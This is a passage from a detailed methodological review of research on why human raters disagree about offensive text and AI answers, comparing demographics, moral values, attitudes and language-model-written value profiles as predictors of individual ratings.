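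Chance could produce most of these gaps. Lo and colleagues used chi-squared tests, which don't account for each volunteer supplying many of the judgments. If the volunteers' individual averages for acceptability had a standard deviation of 0.4 points, which is modest on this scale, splitting them at random into groups of 41 and 16 would produce a gap of more than 0.23 points about one time in 20. None of the moral gaps is that large. A random split into 34 and 20, the numbers of women and men, would produce a gap of more than 0.22 points equally often. Only the gender gap for Bailey is larger than that, and one such result among 12 comparisons is not surprising.

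The volunteers also did not all read the same comments. Each judged 210, and on average fewer than six people judged any one comment. The 16 members of the smaller cluster may therefore have found more attacks on Rowling only because their comments contained more. A model with intercepts for each comment and each volunteer would correct for this, and including both moral profile and gender in it would test the second meaning of "independent". The sample would still be too small to separate two predictors with effects this similar in size.

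A sample of 57 can show that people of the same gender have very different moral profiles and suggest which controversies are worth studying with more people. The reversal between DeGeneres and Tate is a good candidate because Sap and colleagues found a similar reversal for traditionalism between swearing and racist posts.

### Does rating first change the questionnaire answers?

The participants in the 21-country study answered the questionnaire immediately after scoring 40 comments, many of them insulting. Reading the comments may have raised their care scores. If it raised everyone's score equally, the slope of 0.14 would not change. But people who had just marked many comments as offensive may have raised theirs more, to seem consistent. The ratings would then influence the care scores, and the mediation analysis would count this as an effect of care on the ratings.

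A small shift in care scores would be enough to produce the whole association. Under the same generous assumption about the spread of those scores, people whose ratings were one point harsher on average would need to score only 0.2 points higher on care. Each foundation has six items, so this is little more than the 0.17 points by which a score changes when one answer moves by one step.

The order of the tasks may not explain everything. A wish to be consistent should produce a positive slope in every region, but the slope in the Sinosphere was negative. The care items are also about kindness and suffering in general, so their connection to a rude comment is not immediately obvious. The connection was much more obvious in Sap and colleagues' first study.

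Asking the moral questions first has its own risk, since people who have just answered 36 of them may judge comments more strictly or pay more attention to harm. Lo and colleagues list the questionnaire before the rating task when describing CADE. Trager, Vargas and colleagues (2025) also had raters take MFQ-2 beforehand for *MFTCXplain*, a dataset of 3,000 tweets in four languages. *Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales* (2026) describes a similar survey before rating that also covers personality and attitudes to social hierarchy. Comparing these projects with the 21-country study cannot show whether the order matters, because they differ from it in too many other ways. For instance, three of the four languages in *MFTCXplain* had a single rater.

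A researcher could determine how much of the association between care and the ratings is due to task order by giving a random half of the raters the questionnaire first and comparing the slope of care in the two halves. Davani and colleagues already gave the definition of offensiveness to only half of their participants, so this would have required little extra work. With about 2,150 people in each half, they would probably have detected the difference if task order accounted for half of the association.

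## Demographics, attitudes and text in one statistical model

In the 21-country D3CODE data, raters with higher care scores gave slightly higher offensiveness ratings. Care scores may vary with age, gender and country, so a fair test of their effect needs to include all four in one model. Maurer and colleagues built such a model and added the wording of each comment. They applied it to D3CODE, POPQUORN, the Measuring Hate Speech corpus and the data of Kumar and colleagues, using over 8,000 raters and 205,000 judgments in total.

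### How the model discards weak effects

The team described each comment by features that software can count, such as long words, names of people, hedges ("maybe", "I think") and words from four dictionaries of slurs and insults. They started with over 300 features and dropped near-duplicates, which left 113 for POPQUORN. Their model extends the mixed-effects equation used earlier:

$$y_{ij} = b_0 + \sum_k b_k T_{ik} + \sum_l c_l F_{jl} + \sum_{k<m} d_{km} T_{ik} T_{im} + \sum_{k,l} g_{kl} T_{ik} F_{jl} + u_i + v_j + e_{ij}$$

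T stands for the characteristics of rater i, and F for the features of comment j. The first set of products lets one characteristic change the effect of another, so age can matter differently for liberals and conservatives. The second set lets a characteristic matter more for some comments than others. As before, u and v are random intercepts for the rater and the comment.

These products make the model very large, with 455 effects for POPQUORN and 816 for D3CODE. If none of the 816 were real, ordinary 90% intervals would still exclude zero for about 80 of them. The team therefore used a horseshoe prior. In Bayesian statistics, a prior is the assumption about a coefficient that the data then revise. The horseshoe prior assumes that most coefficients are close to zero and a few may be large:

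$$b_k \sim N(0, \tau^2 \lambda_k^2)$$

All the effects share τ, which is small and pulls every coefficient towards zero. Each effect has its own λ, which can grow if the data strongly support that effect. When predictors are uncorrelated, the model keeps roughly this fraction of a raw estimate with standard error s:

$$\frac{\tau^2 \lambda_k^2}{\tau^2 \lambda_k^2 + s_k^2}$$

Suppose τλ is 0.05 and the raw estimate is 0.19. With a standard error of 0.045, the model keeps 55% of the estimate, or about 0.10. With a standard error of 0.16, it keeps 9%, or about 0.02.

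Maurer and colleagues say that an effect "survives" if its 90% credible interval, the range that contains the coefficient with 90% probability given the data and the prior, excludes zero. Survival depends on the certainty of the estimate as well as the size of the effect, so a tiny effect can survive in a large dataset while a much larger one does not survive in a small dataset. An effect that does not survive may therefore still be real.

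### Which rater characteristics survive on their own

| Dataset | Raters analysed | Beliefs in the model | Rater characteristics that survive alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPQUORN | 262 | No attitude scale | None |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 1,385 | Political ideology | None |
| D3CODE | 4,309, in two halves | Six moral foundations | Care, in both halves |
| Kumar and colleagues | Three subsets, about 16% of the data | General views on toxic content, technology and religion; two answers about each comment | The two answers about each comment, in all three subsets |

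POPQUORN has no attitude scale, so it cannot show whether attitudes predict ratings better than demographics do. In Measuring Hate Speech, ideology predicted ratings no better than race, gender or age, but that result comes from a small part of the corpus. The full corpus has 50,070 comments and 11,143 raters, according to *Rating the Raters* (2026). The analysis kept only comments with at least three raters who had each judged ten or more comments, which left about one rater in eight.

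D3CODE provides the best evidence for measured values in this study. The team randomly split its raters into two halves of about 2,150 people and fitted a separate model to each. The models included gender, age, country and socio-economic status, yet care was the only rater characteristic associated by itself with offensiveness ratings in both halves. This association is therefore unlikely to be due to chance differences in who took part. However, it is small, accounting for about 1% of the variance in ratings even on a generous estimate.

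The team's coding of the variables may also have put demographics at a disadvantage. In a model with interactions, the coefficient for gender is the gap between women and men when the variables that interact with gender equal zero. The text features average zero, but the team did not standardise the moral foundation scores, which run from 1 to 5. Unless they centred the scores, the gender coefficient describes people with a care score of zero, which nobody can have. This matters less if the prior shrank the interactions between gender and the foundations. The prior may also have favoured care over the other five foundations, because it tends to keep one of several correlated predictors and shrink the rest.

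### Two answers that nearly repeat the rating

The final models took nearly 58 days of computing. Because of software limits, the team analysed only three random subsets of Kumar and colleagues' data. In all three, the only characteristics that remained were whether the rater was fine with seeing the comment and whether they thought it should be removed.

Maurer and colleagues list both answers among the rater characteristics, although a rater gives new answers for every comment. They acknowledge that the answers differ from general attitudes, and suggest that item-specific questions may account for more of the variation than broad demographics do. That may be true, but it is weak evidence for giving raters a questionnaire. To learn whether a new rater wants a comment removed, a developer would have to show them the comment, and could then ask for the rating itself instead of predicting it.

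Including these answers also hides the effects of other characteristics. If religious raters give higher toxicity ratings because they want more comments removed, religion explains little more once the model includes whether the rater wants this comment removed. The importance of religion was not retained by itself in all three subsets, but this does not contradict its large effect in Kumar and colleagues' own regression.

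General attitudes appear mainly in interactions in these data. The link between being fine with a comment and rating it as less toxic varied with whether the rater saw toxic comments as a problem, and the link between wanting a comment removed and its toxicity rating varied with the importance of religion. Both interactions involve a rater's other answers about the same comment, so a developer needs those answers to use them. Another interaction, between a rater's view of technology's effect on society and whether they had been a target of toxic comments, would be easier to use because a developer could ask about both before any rating begins.

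### Why POPQUORN's group differences lose significance

Pei and Jurgens reported clear differences between demographic groups' ratings in the POPQUORN dataset in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023). They recruited raters to match the US population on sex, age and race, and asked each to score 50 Reddit comments for offensiveness from 1 to 5. Black raters gave higher scores than every other racial group, and people over 60 gave higher scores than middle-aged people. Non-binary raters gave lower scores than men, while women's and men's scores did not differ. Pei and Jurgens inferred that a classifier trained on white raters' labels may underestimate how offensive a comment is to Black and Asian people.

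None of these differences stayed significant once Maurer and colleagues gave each rater an intercept, because the standard errors became about 3.6 times as large. The increase shows how much of the variation comes from people's stable strictness. If each rater scores m comments, the square of this ratio should be about

$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

where ρ is the share of the variance due to stable differences between raters, after removing differences between comments. With 50 comments per rater, ρ comes to about 0.24 (a new calculation). The 13,036 judgments therefore contain about as much information on group differences as 1,000 judgments from 1,000 different people would.

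The correction is fair to characteristics such as race, which are constant within a rater, because the relevant sample for a question about groups of people is the raters, not their judgments. Completely free intercepts for each rater could absorb the effects of such characteristics, since the model could describe any racial gap equally well as a set of differences between individuals. Random intercepts avoid this problem by assuming that individual deviations average zero around what the model predicts from the rater's characteristics. A consistent gap between groups therefore still shows up in the coefficient for the group, and POPQUORN's coefficients stayed almost the same. The correction applies equally to attitudes measured once per rater. Care survived it in D3CODE, where each half had about eight times as many raters as POPQUORN.

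In the corrected results, the 95% interval for the gap between women and men runs from -0.16 to 0.13 points, which is good reason to doubt that gender has a large average effect. The data don't rule out a large average effect of race or age. For Black raters, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if the true gap was about 0.45 points or more. Raters aged 25 to 39 scored comments 0.26 to 0.30 points lower than those over 65, with p-values between 0.06 and 0.08, so age may well matter.

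Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, calculated how much variance recorded rater characteristics explain in ten sets of ratings. They left out rater intercepts because adding them barely changed the coefficients, which is reasonable for estimating explained variance but would not be for testing significance. Demographics explained 2.9% of the variance in POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings. Sixteen random predictors would explain about 1%, so demographics probably account for only about a tenth of the stable differences between these raters (another new calculation).

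In Hu and Collier's comparison, datasets with attitudes did not consistently have higher figures than datasets with only demographics. Kumar and colleagues' data, which include attitudes and online habits, had the highest figure, 10.6%. But the second study by Sap and colleagues, which also recorded attitudes, had 4.5%, while two datasets with only demographics had 9.7% and 9.1%. The tasks and pools of raters differ too much for these figures to settle which kind of predictor is better, though they do show that recording attitudes doesn't guarantee a large gain.

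### When a characteristic matters only for some people or comments

Maurer and colleagues conclude that interactions are crucial. In Measuring Hate Speech, neither age nor ideology remained a predictor on its own, but their interaction did. Older conservatives gave lower ratings on average than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals. The gap between age groups was widest at the two ends of the political scale. Averaging over liberals and conservatives would hide most of the effect of age, so a developer who used only age or only ideology would miss this pattern.

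Other interactions are between rater characteristics and a comment's wording. In POPQUORN, the number of hateful words in a comment had little effect on younger raters' scores, but the effect increased with rater age. In D3CODE, women tended to give higher ratings than men to comments containing slurs about prostitution, which mostly target women. Gender may therefore matter for a particular kind of insult even though women's and men's ratings are similar on average. About 40% of the surviving effects in D3CODE were interactions between rater characteristics and words of this kind.

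About half of D3CODE's surviving effects appeared in both halves of the raters. This was an easy test, because both groups came from the same pool and judged the same comments. The remaining effects could also be real. If every effect were real but had only a slightly better than even chance of surviving in each group, about half would fail to recur. But developers have reason to be wary of any interaction found in a single sample. For instance, the link between living in Egypt and reacting to abusive words survived only in the first group.

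The models also overstate the certainty of interactions. A random intercept allows raters to differ in general strictness, but not in how strongly they react to hateful words. A few older raters who react very strongly could create an apparent effect of age, and the model would count each of their judgments as separate evidence for it. The team corrected this mistake for demographics, but it still affects the interactions between raters and text. Avoiding it requires random slopes, which let the effect of a text feature vary from rater to rater. Maurer and colleagues say there is a case for including them, but that they were computationally infeasible. The design of the model may therefore partly explain why interactions remained when group effects did not.

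One interaction in Measuring Hate Speech was an artefact. Hindu raters seemed to react differently to comments with many misspellings, slang words and non-Latin characters. When the team read these comments, they found that more Hindu raters than usual had happened to receive them and tended to rate them as not hateful.

In *Not Just Who or What*, Hoeken, Alaçam and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern with a different method. In their study, 48 raters judged whether a particular word was hateful in each of about 4,000 sentences. The researchers used Cramér's V to measure how strongly different factors were associated with agreeing with the majority. It was 0.02 for gender, 0.035 for age, 0.07 for ethnicity and 0.14 for the individual rater. The highest value, 0.29, was for the combination of the individual rater and the aspect of a person that the word described, such as appearance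 or profession.

Much of that 0.29 comes from the number of combinations. The 48 raters and roughly ten word categories make about 480 combinations, and with 12,000 judgments, chance alone would give a V of about 0.20. For the 48 raters alone, chance would give only 0.06. The interaction is probably real, but we would expect nearly half of the variance it appears to explain by chance. These results support recording which comments a rater is strict about as well as the rater's overall strictness.

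### Disagreement that no recorded group explains

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos asked whether any way of grouping the raters could explain why a post splits opinion. Their measure of polarization is 0 when the ratings of a post have a single peak and rises to 1 as a second peak becomes as tall as the first. For each post, they looked for the group of three or more raters with the least polarized ratings. They called the polarization that remained in that group "inherent", meaning that no grouping, known or unknown, could explain it. Suppose five people rate a post 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5. Every group of three or more has a polarization of at least 0.5, so the inherent polarization is 0.5.

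Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos found inherent polarization in the data of Sap and colleagues and of Kumar and colleagues, where most posts have five or six raters. They found none in DICES, two collections of chatbot conversations in which roughly 70 to 123 people rated each conversation for safety. They suggest that small panels may lack members of some unidentified group whose presence would explain the split.

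A simpler explanation is that if 11 people use a five-point scale, at least three must give the same rating, and a group of three identical ratings has no polarization. Inherent polarization is therefore impossible on any post with 11 or more raters. Finding none in DICES doesn't show that demographics or attitudes explain the disagreement there, because three people who agree about one conversation may have nothing else in common. The result is a good reason to collect more than five judgments per post, but it doesn't show how much of the disagreement can't be explained.

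Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos also tested recorded groups, including demographic and attitude groups in Kumar and colleagues' data. Their score for a group's link to polarization, which runs from -1 to 1, was 0.21 for Black raters, 0.16 for bisexual raters and 0.30 for people who said toxic comments are never a problem. The scores for political groups, men and women were not significant. The 0.30 comes from only 92 annotations, so it does not establish that this attitude matters more than race. It is also unclear what a positive score means. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos interpret it as disagreement with other groups, but their formula gives a positive score when a group's own members are more divided than a random group of the same size.

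Comparing recorded characteristics with rater identity gives a better estimate of what the characteristics miss. *iNews* (2025) does this for ratings of how emotionally arousing people found news posts. Post content alone explained 13.1% of the variance. Adding the recorded characteristics raised this to 28.6%, and adding each rater's identity instead raised it to 31.7%. Beyond post content, the characteristics captured about five sixths of what identity captured, far more than demographics did in POPQUORN. *iNews* recorded an unusually wide range of characteristics, some of which may predict emotional reactions well. But a long list of answers can also identify individuals, so the advantage might not carry over to new raters.

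## Predicting raters the model has not seen

The model in the *iNews* analysis was fitted using its raters' own judgments, but developers usually need predictions for new raters. Sorensen and colleagues compared three ways of describing such raters: their demographics, a sample of their past judgments, and a value profile that a language model writes from those judgments.

### How a language model writes a value profile

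The team randomly divided each rater's judgments into two parts, with at least two judgments in each. A language model read the first part and listed values or beliefs that the rater might hold. The team allowed it to speculate and asked it for general beliefs that could apply in other situations. A second model, the decoder, read this list and an item from the second part, then predicted the rater's judgment of that item. The rater's actual judgment was the correct answer.

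Sorensen and colleagues trained the decoder but not the model that wrote the profiles. Training both might have produced a code that predicted judgments well but meant nothing to a human reader. As a check, they gave Google's Gemini model two profiles and two sets of predictions and asked it to match them. It was right 80% to 96% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 50% for guessing. The profiles therefore seem to affect the predictions mostly through their plain meaning.

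The team measured usable information on the half of the raters held out of the decoder's training. Each of these raters had already judged at least two items, because the language model needs prior judgments to write a profile, while demographics require none.

| Dataset | What the raters judge | Raters | Judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | American survey questions | 10,000 | 731,000 |
| Kumar and colleagues | Toxicity of online comments | 864 | 37,000 |
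| DICES | Toxicity of chatbot conversations | 160 | 65,000 |
| ValuePrism | Whether an action is moral | 4,500 | 199,000 |
| Habermas | Statements about British issues | 259 | 3,100 |
| PRISM | Which of two AI answers is better | 1,400 | 8,000 |

For ValuePrism, the team treated each written value, right or duty as a rater, in place of a person. The team gave less weight to the two small datasets, Habermas and PRISM.

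### Past judgments, profiles and demographics compared

The table gives the usable information in nats. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best of the three models the team tried, wrote the profiles used here. The last column uses up to 32 past judgments for OpinionQA, Kumar and colleagues' dataset, and ValuePrism, up to 16 for DICES, and up to 8 for the two small datasets.

| Dataset | Demographics | Profile | Profile and demographics | One past judgment | Most past judgments |
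|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | 0.128 | 0.117 | 0.158 | 0.023 | 0.158 |
| Kumar and colleagues | 0.003 | 0.060 | 0.059 | 0.016 | 0.079 |
| DICES | 0.002 | 0.074 | 0.070 | 0.025 | 0.105 |
| ValuePrism | none recorded | 0.286 | none recorded | 0.114 | 0.305 |
| Habermas | 0.016 | 0.022 | 0.053 | 0.025 | 0.042 |
| PRISM | 0.005 | 0.020 | 0.016 | 0.007 | 0.009 |

On the four large datasets, past judgments contained the most information, and the profiles preserved 71% to 94% of it. Demographics contained almost none on the two toxicity datasets, but slightly more than the profiles did on OpinionQA.

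Even the better descriptions leave a lot unexplained. For the comments collected by Kumar and colleagues, the decoder's typical probability for a rater's actual label was 56.6% with no description, 56.8% with demographics, 60.1% with a profile and 61.3% with up to 32 past judgments.

A single past judgment carried more information than the full list of demographics on both toxicity datasets. This makes any questionnaire harder to justify, because showing a new rater one comment takes less time than asking 18 questions.

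Sorensen and colleagues report that combining profiles with demographics generally gave the best predictions. The combination clearly beat both profiles alone and demographics alone only on OpinionQA and Habermas. On the toxicity datasets, adding demographics to a profile made no difference or slightly worsened the predictions.

The DICES profiles may have preserved less than the reported 71%. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which wrote the profiles, received the whole first part of each rater's judgments, which for DICES would be about 200 on average, while the decoder in the comparison received at most 16. With all 200, the decoder might have extracted much more, which would lower the profiles' share. The result also depends on the model that writes the profiles. When two smaller Google models wrote them, predictions for DICES were worse than with no description. A newer model than Gemini 1.5 Pro might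 preserve more.

### Which of the "demographics" are beliefs

On OpinionQA, most of the demographic information comes from politics. Political ideology alone provided 0.091 nats and party affiliation 0.069. Religion provided 0.022, race 0.004, and sex, education and income 0.002 each. Politics predicts these answers well because many of the survey questions are themselves political and so overlap considerably with the predictors.

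The toxicity data from Kumar and colleagues include 18 variables that Sorensen and colleagues call demographic. Eight of them are: two about gender, and one each about race, age, education, transgender identity, LGBTQ status and parenthood. Two are attitudes about whether toxic comments are a problem and what impact technology has. The importance of religion is closer to a value, and political affiliation measures ideology. Of the other six, four record which media the rater uses and two record experience of toxic content.

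The two attitudes did no better than the true demographics. The question about toxic comments provided 0.001 nats, the same as race or age, and the question about technology provided nothing measurable. Only the importance of religion stood out, at 0.010 nats. It also had the largest odds ratio in Kumar and colleagues' analysis.

Religion alone provided more than three times as much information as all 18 variables together (0.003). The likely cause is overfitting, since the decoder learned from only about 430 raters. The 0.003 figure therefore probably underestimates how much information both the attitudes and the demographics provide.

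In the paper's full results for OpinionQA, what it calls "value columns" provided 0.106 nats and "identity columns" provided 0.015. The identity columns almost certainly exclude ideology and party, since either alone provided far more than 0.015. On the toxicity data, the value columns provided 0.005 nats and the identity columns nothing. Beliefs therefore predicted new raters' answers to a political survey much better than background did, but predicted their judgments of comments only very slightly better.

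On PRISM, the most relevant of these datasets for reward models, the identity columns reduced the loss by 0.013 nats, slightly more than the value columns (0.008), raters' descriptions of themselves (0.006) or their stated preferences (0.004). These differences mean little, because the loss with no description was 0.684, barely better than the 0.693 of a coin toss, and each rater supplied only about six choices.

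### Sorting raters into two, four or eight groups

Sorensen and colleagues also tested whether a few shared profiles could replace thousands of personal ones. They drew 100 profiles at random and used the decoder to measure how well each predicted each training rater's judgments. They then searched for the two, four or eight profiles that gave the lowest total loss when every rater was assigned to the best-fitting one. They placed each new rater in the group that best fitted the first part of the rater's judgments. Unlike earlier methods of grouping raters by their judgments, this method works even if no two people have judged the same item.

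| Dataset | Two groups | Four groups | Eight groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES | 60% | 88% | 93% |
| OpinionQA | 56% | 69% | 77% |
| Kumar and colleagues | -5% | 37% | 46% |
| ValuePrism | 0% | 20% | 23% |

The percentages are shares of the information in past judgments. For two groups on OpinionQA, the paper's main text gives 51% instead of 56%.

The profile groups did better than the best single demographic category. On DICES, two groups provided 0.064 nats, while country provided 0.002. On the toxicity comments, four groups provided 0.029, while the importance of religion provided 0.010. The gap was smaller on OpinionQA, where four groups provided 0.109 and ideology provided 0.091. The comparison favours the profile groups, though, because the team assigned each new rater to a group using that rater's own judgments.

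On OpinionQA, one of the two groups was almost entirely self-described conservatives and the other was mostly liberals, although the method had no access to anyone's politics. On DICES, the four groups had nearly the same mix of age, gender, race, education and country. With 160 raters, or about 40 per group, moderate demographic differences could have gone undetected.

The shares of usable information kept in DICES (60%, 88% and 93%) are close to what we would expect if raters differed along one continuous scale, though the team suggests that most raters may fall into a few "modes" of agreement. Cutting a normally distributed trait into two, four or eight groups, with the cuts in the best places, keeps about 64%, 88% and 97% of its variance, although variance and usable information are not quite the same thing.

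The descriptions of the two DICES groups suggest that that scale may be general strictness. One begins with "High tolerance for offensive language and behavior" and the other with "Strong reaction to overt negativity or hate speech". Much of what the profiles capture on DICES may therefore be strictness, which a developer could estimate from a rater's average score without a language model. OpinionQA's percentages rise more slowly, which suggests that its respondents differ along more than one dimension.

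Grouping made predictions slightly worse on the Habermas data, a survey of British opinion. But the paper's appendix lists the DICES profiles, which contain phrases about offensive language, as the groups for this survey. If the team used those profiles, we can't conclude anything about British opinion from this result.

### When demographics identify the rater

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) compared predictions for raters the model had seen in training with predictions for raters it had not. They combined five datasets in which people judged how intimate, offensive, polite, safe or positive a text was. The datasets contain 147,297 judgments from 2,614 raters and record each rater's age, gender, race and education. The team trained Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, on the text alone, or on the text with these four demographics, an arbitrary ID number for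 the rater, or both.

When the model had seen the raters but not the texts, adding demographics improved predictions on all five tasks. Adding the raters' ID numbers improved them much more, and demographics then made no substantial further difference. When the raters were new, adding demographics, ID numbers or both improved predictions negligibly at most. An ID number cannot help with a new rater, but demographics could have helped if the model had learned how, for example, older and younger people judge texts differently.

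Orlikowski and colleagues then found that the demographics had improved predictions mainly for raters with a unique combination of the four attributes. That combination identified each of these raters in the model just as an ID number would.

Orlikowski and colleagues ran each version 30 times, so luck in training is unlikely to explain the results. One of their five datasets has only 104 raters, however, and they scored predictions by whether the model picked the right label, which can miss small improvements in its probabilities. But Sorensen and colleagues, who scored the probabilities, also found that demographics carried almost no information about judgments of chatbot conversations. Orlikowski and colleagues did not test attitudes, but they cite a smaller experiment by Jiang and colleagues, with 600 training examples, in which attitudes directly related to the task mattered more than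 demographics.

The same problem affects the gains that Zhang and Çöltekin attribute to socio-demographic attributes. They split their data by text, so the same raters could appear in both training and testing. Their published counts imply that all but one of the 2,263 raters in the hate speech test, and about two thirds of those in the toxicity test, had also supplied training data. They argue that earlier studies found little because they used one attribute at a time, and that combining more attributes reveals more. But combining more attributes also identifies individual raters more precisely. When Sorensen and colleagues used 18 variables at once on toxicity data from the same source and tested on new raters, they found a gain of only 0.003 nats.

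*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) also reports good results with demographics. Its model contains several specialised subnetworks and uses information about the rater, including demographics, to choose which of them handle each judgment. In four of the five datasets, between 85% and 92% of raters appeared in both training and testing. In the fifth, the toxicity data from Kumar and colleagues, only 40% did, yet the model predicted ratings better than all the models it was compared with in every demographic group. This is some evidence that demographics can help with new raters, but the other models also differed in design, so demographics may not explain the improvement.

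### Small differences that appear in averages

A fact that barely helps to predict one person's judgment might still help to predict a group's average judgment. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on DICES, D3CODE and POPQUORN. Each model estimated how a broad population would see a text, then predicted whether a particular rater would find it offensive. One version received no information about the rater, another received the rater's demographics, and a third received the demographics and also had to reason about how they might matter.

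The table gives average results for nine models that the team prompted but did not train on these datasets, so every rater was new to them.

| Measure | No description | Demographics | Demographics with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy for individuals | 58.7% | 58.9% | 58.8% |
| Squared error for group averages | 0.263 | 0.230 | 0.235 |
| Squared error for the average of all raters | 0.191 | 0.132 | 0.128 |

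In four other models that the team did train, demographics slightly lowered the accuracy for individuals but still reduced both errors for averages.

Wang and colleagues attribute this pattern to personal differences cancelling out in averages. If personal differences contribute a variance of σ² to single judgments, they contribute only σ²/n to the average of n people. Suppose judgments of one text have a variance of 0.20, of which demographics explain 3%, or 0.006. When we predict one person's judgment, the remaining 0.194 is far larger than the part demographics explain. For the average of 30 people from the same group, the variance from personal differences shrinks to about 0.0065, while the variance between groups stays at 0.006.

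This explains the gain for group averages but not the larger gain for all raters together, because differences between groups also roughly cancel out over the whole pool. A simpler cause is that a model with no description tends to give the same yes-or-no answer for every rater of a text, which puts its predicted average close to 0 or 1. Varied descriptions lead to varied answers and a less extreme average. The models' direct estimates of public opinion also became less extreme. Without demographics, the models estimated for 37.1% of texts that under a tenth of people would be offended. With demographics, this share fell to 26.9%, while the true figure was 16.8%. Repeating the experiment with demographics shuffled among the raters would show how much of the gain depends on accurate descriptions.

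The demographic differences were small. No single characteristic explained more than 6.2% of the variation among raters of the same text. Pairs of raters agreed 63% to 71% of the time, and belonging to the same group changed this rate by at most 3.1 percentage points. Demographics can therefore help a developer check whether a panel is missing a group with a different average rating, but they are nearly useless for predicting how an individual member of that group will rate.

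### Attitudes and experiences disclosed on Reddit

In one study, demographics predicted judgments better than attitudes did. Henderson, Omoomi and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms*, used a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The data contain 212,000 verdicts from 13,000 commenters on 21,000 posts. The team searched the commenters' other comments on the forum for statements about themselves, rather than giving them a questionnaire, and sorted these statements into demographics, attitudes, experiences (such as hobbies and work) and relationships.

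For each verdict, the model received the post and up to five of the commenter's other comments. The table gives F1 scores, where 100 is perfect.

| Comments given to the model | F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 56.0 |
| About relationships | 56.0 |
| About experiences | 56.1 |
| Stating attitudes | 57.4 |
| Stating demographics | 58.6 |
| Five at random | 58.1 |
| The five most similar to the post | 62.6 |

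The categories are too loose for a fair test of attitudes against demographics. A comment counted as an attitude if it contained a phrase like "I think" or "I believe", so a comment about fear of driving would qualify. In a manual check of 100 comments from each category, 17 attitude comments and nine demographic comments were not clear statements about the writer. The demographic category also included statements such as being an omnivore or happily married. The model was given whole comments, so a comment that mentioned the writer's age might also describe a family quarrel. The model did almost as well with five random comments as with five demographic ones.

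Henderson and colleagues split their data by situation, so the model could have seen the same commenters in training. The five most similar comments came from the same forum, where people regularly judge one another's conflicts, so many of them were probably verdicts on similar cases. That would help explain their success, and it would fit Sorensen and colleagues' finding that past judgments predict new ones best.

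### Inferred values and measured values

Sorensen and colleagues inferred raters' profiles from their judgments, so they have not shown that a questionnaire would predict judgments equally well. They note that a survey could elicit a profile directly, and that they inferred profiles because they had no such data.

Inferred profiles have an advantage because they can describe how someone rates instead of what that person values. The DICES profiles include phrases such as "Narrow definition of toxicity" and "Focus on last turn in the conversation". These rating habits help predict further ratings of conversations, but no standard values questionnaire measures them. This is an extreme case of predictor-judgment overlap, since the description and the prediction both come from the same task. The profile may also be wrong about why someone rates as they do. Someone who marks few conversations as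 toxic might believe strongly in free speech or might be rushing.

In principle, a measured value could predict better than an inferred one. On ValuePrism, where each "rater" was defined by a value and its judgments were about that value, the value itself provided 0.358 nats of information and the profile inferred from the judgments provided 0.286, about 80% as much. But a person's judgment of a rude comment also depends on their mood, the instructions and how they read the comment, so even a perfectly accurate list of their values might predict it poorly.

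Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertIVS*, started from questionnaire answers, but used them to predict answers to the same questionnaire. They took 480 people in 12 countries from the World Values Survey, an international poll on matters such as religion, corruption and trust. For each person, language models summarized the answers on 13 topics and the person's demographics. Another model then played that person and filled in the questionnaire. Its answers matched the originals 90.78% of the time, where a match meant only that the two answers leaned the same way.

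Demographics are bound to be nearly redundant in such a test. If a profile already records that a woman considers religion very important, her age adds almost nothing to a prediction of how she will answer the question about religion. The 90.78% mainly measures how much of the original answers the summary preserved. In a harder test, the team hid one topic, predicted it from the rest, and reported a 5.3% improvement over an earlier method. Those predictions still concerned the same person's opinions in the same survey. Neither test involved rating a post or choosing between AI answers, so demographics might still improve predictions based on measured values for those tasks.

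D3CODE would allow a direct test, since it contains each rater's moral foundation scores and enough of their judgments to infer a profile. A researcher could train one decoder with the moral scores, another with demographics, a third with both and a fourth with profiles inferred from some of each rater's judgments, then compare their losses on the same new raters. The moral scores might well do worse than the inferred profiles, because the care foundation explained so little of the variance in those ratings.

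## Building preference types from questionnaires or from demographic labels

Most of the evidence comes from people rating offensive text, but a developer who wants to sort a chat assistant's users into preference types has to predict which of several AI answers a person will choose. Raters' beliefs may matter less for these choices, because answers differ in many ways that have little to do with values, and because AI models tend to express similar values.

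### Whether results on toxicity carry over

Length is one of those other differences. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, brought back 530 of the 1,500 people who had contributed to PRISM two years earlier and asked them to compare four models. Each extra 100 characters in a model's opening answer was associated with 57% higher odds that a participant would choose it. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, argue more generally that a preference for one answer reflects both agreement with its values and judgments of its helpfulness, accuracy and fluency.

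Values may also fail to predict raters' choices because the answers on offer all reflect the same values. For example, a rater's traditionalism cannot affect a choice among four secular answers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* describes a test of 21 language models on everyday prompts, using two dimensions that the political scientists Inglehart and Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values (religion, family, authority) to secular-rational ones, and the other from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression (autonomy, tolerance, a say in decisions). For the average model, only 15% of sets of four answers included a traditional one, and 30% included one that favoured survival values.

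When the team instead asked a single model to write four answers with diverse values, the two figures rose to 60% and 53%. They produced the answers in the Community Alignment dataset this way. PRISM's answers came from ordinary sampling, which may be one reason Sorensen and colleagues learned little about choices in PRISM from either values or demographics. Their result is therefore weak evidence that values don't matter for chat.

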